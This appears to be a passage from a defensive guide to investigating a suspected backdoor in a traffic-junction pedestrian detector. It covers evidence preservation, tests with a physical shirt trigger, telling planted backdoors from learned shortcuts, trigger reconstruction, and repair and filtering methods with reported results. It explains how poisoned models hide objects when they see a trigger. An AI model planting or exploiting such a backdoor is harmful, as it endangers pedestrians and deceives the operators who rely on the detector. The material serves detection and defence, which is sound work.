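The team first saves the evidence, because a rollback or an automatic update can overwrite it. It copies the model file from the camera itself, hashes the copy, and keeps it with the class list, the confidence threshold, the software versions, the logs and the original, unresized frames. It also saves the scanner's settings and random seed, since another run of trigger inversion may produce a different patch.

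The team then runs the saved frames through a fresh copy of the file on the same type of camera. If the detector now finds the pedestrians, the fault may be in the first camera's memory or in how it prepared the images. If it still misses them, the team tries the original PyTorch model to see whether the conversion caused the problem.

Three frames can't show whether the shirt caused the misses or whether rain, dusk or a hidden leg did. A colleague should walk across the junction in the shirt at different times of day, then repeat each crossing in a plain shirt of similar brightness. The team can use the same paired test as for the trigger panel, but it must not count the three original misses, because they are why it chose this shirt. If the effect persists, the team changes one thing at a time, for example by printing the pattern on a card, removing its colour or putting it on a van.

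Finally, the team repeats the test on other detectors. At least one should come from different base weights and different training images. A detector retrained on the suspect's own data is also useful, if the team can make one. The results narrow down the cause:

| Detectors that miss people in the shirt | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Only the suspect | Altered weights or training process, or a quirk of one training run | Compare the weights with a trusted ancestor |
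| The suspect and models retrained on its data | Poisoned data, or a shortcut learned from honest data | Search the training images for the print |
| The suspect and others built on the same base weights | A weakness in the base weights | Test the base model's other descendants |
| Unrelated detectors as well | A natural weakness that many detectors share | Collect more varied training images |
| Only the converted version | The conversion | Keep both versions for investigation |

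### Planted backdoors and learned shortcuts

A natural trojan can behave like a planted backdoor even though nobody has tampered with the model. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that sorts aerial photographs by type of facility. Schools often have a soccer field and military bases rarely do, so the model may learn that a soccer field means a school. A military base could then build a soccer field to avoid recognition.

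To see whether such weaknesses cause false alarms, the researchers looked for clean models that at least half of the competing teams' scanners had flagged as backdoored. In the first object-detection round, the scanners flagged 8 of the 72 clean models this often. Across the rounds with enough cases to study, the share ranged from 4% to 14%. These models tended to have had stronger training against adversarial examples, and in some rounds many of them shared a training dataset. Neither pattern held in every round, and the comparison doesn't prove that the models had weaknesses an attacker could exploit.

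A second experiment tested this more directly on traffic-sign classifiers. For each clean and poisoned model, the researchers optimised patches of three sizes, placing some on the sign and some in the background. The largest patches fooled both clean and poisoned models. The smallest patches on the sign, which covered 5% to 15% of it, had a long tail of high success rates only against the poisoned models.

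Many of those successful patches were rediscoveries of the planted trigger. Of the patches that worked more than 80% of the time and were aimed at a class with a planted trigger, 73% made the model assign the sign to the same class as the attacker's trigger did. Most of the rediscovered triggers looked similar to the originals. After the researchers set aside patches that overlapped with a planted trigger, clean and poisoned models gave similar results. None of the remaining small patches on signs worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers worked almost every time.

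The pattern on the patch also mattered. Small patches showing random noise or an unfamiliar sign almost always had success rates below 10%, although plain black ones sometimes did better. So if a small, specific pattern hides nearly every pedestrian and a control patch hides almost none, the team has good evidence of a planted backdoor.

A lower success rate is much harder to interpret. TrojAI's designers deliberately made their triggers reliable, but real attackers may accept a lower rate, and triggers often become less effective when a camera captures them. A shirt that hides 40% of its wearers from a detector could be either a weak backdoor or a natural trojan. These experiments used classifiers, so the 80% threshold has not been tested on object detectors.

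The training data can help settle such a case. If the print appears on people in 200 unrelated street scenes and none of those people has a box, someone probably planted it. If the dataset contains few people in dark, patterned clothing, a learned shortcut is more likely. However, clean-label poisoning can leave the annotations correct, and an attacker who controlled the training process may have left no trace in the dataset.

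Reese and colleagues also propose a way to search for shortcuts. For one class at a time, the tester compares the error rate p in n images that have some feature with the error rate p′ in n′ images that lack it:

S = (p − p′) / √(q(1 − q)(1/n + 1/n′)),

where q is the error rate in both groups combined. Suppose the detector misses 60 of 400 pedestrians at dusk and 30 of 600 in daylight. Then p is 0.15, p′ is 0.05, q is 0.09 and S is about 5.4, far more than chance would normally produce. If the three people in the printed shirt all crossed at dusk, the light may explain the misses better than the shirt.

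The researchers tried this on a classifier of aerial photographs. For military facilities, images taken between 8 and 9 a.m. differed from the rest with a score of −14.3. This was the most extreme result from nearly 300 time windows, but a search of that size would be very unlikely to produce such a large score by chance. The score still doesn't show that the hour caused the difference, because the method assumes that features such as time and location are independent, and the morning images might come mainly from particular regions.

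A planted backdoor or an accidental shortcut can justify withdrawing the detector, since a missed pedestrian is in the same danger whether or not anyone intended the failure. The decision should depend on how often the trigger works, what happens when it does, and how easily someone could reproduce it. The cause matters more for what the team does next. If someone planted a backdoor, the team has to find out who had access and what else they changed, while a shortcut mainly calls for better training images.

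### How readable reconstructed triggers are

The team may have only a blurred patch that a scanner has reconstructed, with no shirt to test. At the 2024 SaTML conference on secure machine learning, the organisers of a competition on a classifier with 16 backdoors tested how well people could recognise such patches. Reese and colleagues describe an entry called FEUD, which optimised a patch to activate the backdoor, used an AI model to describe it in words, and gave the patch and description to an image generator to redraw the patch more realistically. The organisers then asked 100 people to choose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

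| Planted trigger | Success rate of the trigger | Viewers who recognised FEUD's version |
|---|---|---|
| Clownfish patch | 93% | 92% |
| Fork | 31% | 85% |
| Strawberry patch | 92% | 17% |
| Wood-grain style | 82% | 5% |
| Apple | 39% | 3% |

FEUD had the second-highest average recognition rate in the competition, about 45% over the 12 triggers that the competitors knew beforehand. It was designed for patches and, like most entries, did badly on styles that change the whole image. How well a trigger worked had little to do with how recognisable it was. Most viewers could identify the fork, although it worked on fewer than a third of images. The wood grain was much more effective, but hardly anyone recognised it.

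People recognised the wood grain less often than they would have by guessing, which suggests that the picture misled them. FEUD described it as birds sitting on a tree branch. An image generator tends to produce something realistic even from a poor reconstruction, so the team should treat the result as a suggestion for what to test, and try both the original patch and any real objects the picture resembles. The team also has a harder task than the viewers, who were given eight options to choose from.

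### Rolling back and retraining

Once the team has confirmed the failure, rolling back to an earlier detector is usually the fastest response. The earlier version may have the same backdoor, so the team should first run the confirmed trigger on it and check whether both versions came from the same base weights or dataset. If no earlier version passes, the junction can use fixed signal timings that always give pedestrians time to cross.

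Retraining is the better long-term solution if the team has audited data, trusted base weights and the official model code, since the backdoor could be in any of the three. If the cause was a shortcut, retraining on the same images would probably reproduce it, so the team needs new images that break the pattern, such as correctly labelled people in dark, patterned clothes. The retrained detector then has to go through the whole evaluation gate, including tests with the confirmed trigger.

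### Repairing the weights

Ordinary fine-tuning on a few hundred clean images is an unreliable way to repair a model, though a buyer who cannot retrain may want to try it. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, tested it alongside pruning, which removes parts of the network thought to carry the backdoor. With about 5% of the clean training data, the best of these standard methods left a median ASR of 94.5% on PASCAL VOC and 65.3% on traffic signs.

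The researchers' own method, published in May 2026, creates substitutes for the unknown trigger. It chooses an object that the detector already finds reliably and slightly changes the pixels inside its box, by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. The changes can either give the object a wrong label or make it disappear. If τ is the confidence threshold, w the highest score for a wrong class and m the highest score for any class, the two losses are

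L(wrong label) = ln(1 + e^(τ − w)) and L(disappearance) = ln(1 + e^(m − τ)).

The method gives more weight to the smaller loss, on the assumption that a backdoor makes its own effect easier to produce. For a pedestrian with a score of 0.55, a highest wrong score of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.5, the losses are about 0.91 and 0.72. Disappearance has the smaller loss, so it gets about 55% of the weight.

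Next, the detector trains on both the original and the altered image. An added penalty pushes the correct class's score above the threshold and the other classes' scores below it. The penalty applies only to candidate boxes matched to the chosen object, because the many boxes for background and other objects would otherwise dilute the correction.

These are the median success rates that remained after repair:

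| Backdoors tested | PASCAL VOC, 500 clean images | Traffic signs, 100 clean images |
|---|---|---|
| All | 16.3% | 3.7% |
| Relabelling only | 12.6% | 1.4% |
| Disappearance only | 37.9% | 25.1% |

This is a large improvement, but a pedestrian detector that still misses a quarter of triggered objects is not safe to use. The attack success rates are medians, so half of the repairs left a higher rate. Repair also lowered clean mAP by up to a tenth of its original value. A fall from 50 to 45, for example, would fail the junction team's gate, which allows a loss of two points.

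With a quarter as many clean images, the overall rates rose to 26.9% on VOC and 10.8% on traffic signs. On COCO, the median stayed below 33%. The repair worked about as well on photographs of signs with physical triggers, although the detector's ability to find the correct class varied more. The method does not address ghost boxes.

Knowing the backdoor's effect would help the team choose a repair. On traffic signs, the same method left 13.8% of disappearance attacks working without the added penalty and 25.1% with it. If the team has found the trigger, it can also fine-tune the detector on triggered images with correct annotations. This would address only the trigger the team knows about, and a detector may have several.

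### Scoring a repair

A repair can remove a backdoor by ruining the model, so TrojAI's fidelity score combines two measurements:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before.

Suppose the shirt hides 95% of its wearers before the repair and 38% afterwards, while clean mAP falls from 50 to 45. The 38% is close to the measured result for disappearance on VOC, and the other figures are assumed. Using mAP as the measure of accuracy, the score is

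(0.95 − 0.38) / 0.95 × 45 / 50 = 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.

A repair that removed the backdoor completely but reduced mAP to 27 would also score 0.54. The first detector would still miss many people wearing the shirt, and the second would detect everyone poorly. The team should set separate limits for the two measurements and use fidelity only to compare repairs that meet both.

In TrojAI's tests on image classifiers, Reese and colleagues report that simple weight pruning scored 0.52 for fidelity and left an attack success rate of 24%. A method that rejects suspicious images scored 0.79. A related method, which instead corrects the network's internal signals, scored 0.97 and left an attack success rate of 7%. Its developers had trained it on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored, using examples of their triggers, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar attack.

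Pruning also left models without a backdoor at only 51% accuracy, so there is good reason to confirm an alarm before attempting a repair. The programme concluded that completely removing a backdoor remains unsolved. Repair can reduce the threat, but "defenders cannot be certain that the model is completely clean". A low attack success rate after repair applies only to the triggers the team tested.

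### Filtering the images

The team could also leave the weights unchanged and clean the incoming images with ODPure, which Zeng and colleagues published in September 2026. In their tests, up to 28% of disappearance attacks with a chessboard trigger still worked after cleaning. A digital image of a Poké Ball sticker was harder to remove. With that trigger, 18% to 35% of disappearance attacks and 20% to 46% of relabelling attacks still worked, depending on the dataset and detector.

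ODPure's voting rule may explain some of the failures. It normally keeps an object only if about ten boxes from the 45 repaired copies of the image agree. The final output therefore includes a hidden pedestrian only if it reappears in roughly ten copies, and a false label only if it survives in about as many.

After cleaning with ODPure, accuracy was usually close to the detector's clean score. With the chessboard trigger, mAP was at most 2.7 points below that score and sometimes above it. With a white patch that relabels objects, it was up to 9.4 points below. These scores appear to come from triggered images, so a team should separately measure ODPure's effect on images without triggers.

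ODPure is too slow for live video, and its slow step, image repair, can't be left out. When the researchers skipped it, the trigger still hid objects 94.5% of the time on COCO. A faster filter could reject suspicious frames, but the traffic system would then have to assume that someone might be crossing. Reese and colleagues suggest combining a lightweight filter like this with slower correction of the model offline. If the team has no safe version of the detector to go back to, it could use this combination at the junction temporarily while it retrains the detector.

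### Related models, suppliers and users

The team's SBOMs may show which other detectors came from the same weights or dataset. The team can use the working trigger it now has to test each one in minutes. It should withdraw any detector that responds to the trigger too. A detector that doesn't respond is still suspect, because fine-tuning may have weakened the backdoor, or the attacker may have given that version a different trigger.

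The supplier needs enough information to repeat the test, including the file's hash, the software versions, the triggered and control images, and the results on independent detectors. The team should report what it observed, for example that the detector missed 170 of 200 pedestrians in the shirt and 10 in a plain shirt. It should not call this sabotage unless it has evidence of tampering. If someone at the supplier might be responsible, the team should send the report to the supplier's security contact or management and keep its own copy of the evidence.

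Other users need to know quickly which versions are affected, what can go wrong and which version is safe. Anyone who sees the trigger could print it on a shirt, so the team can first share a picture of it privately with the supplier and with operators who need to test their own detectors, and publish it once they have withdrawn the affected versions. If the trigger is already public or someone is using it, waiting offers little protection, and the team should give operators the full details at once.
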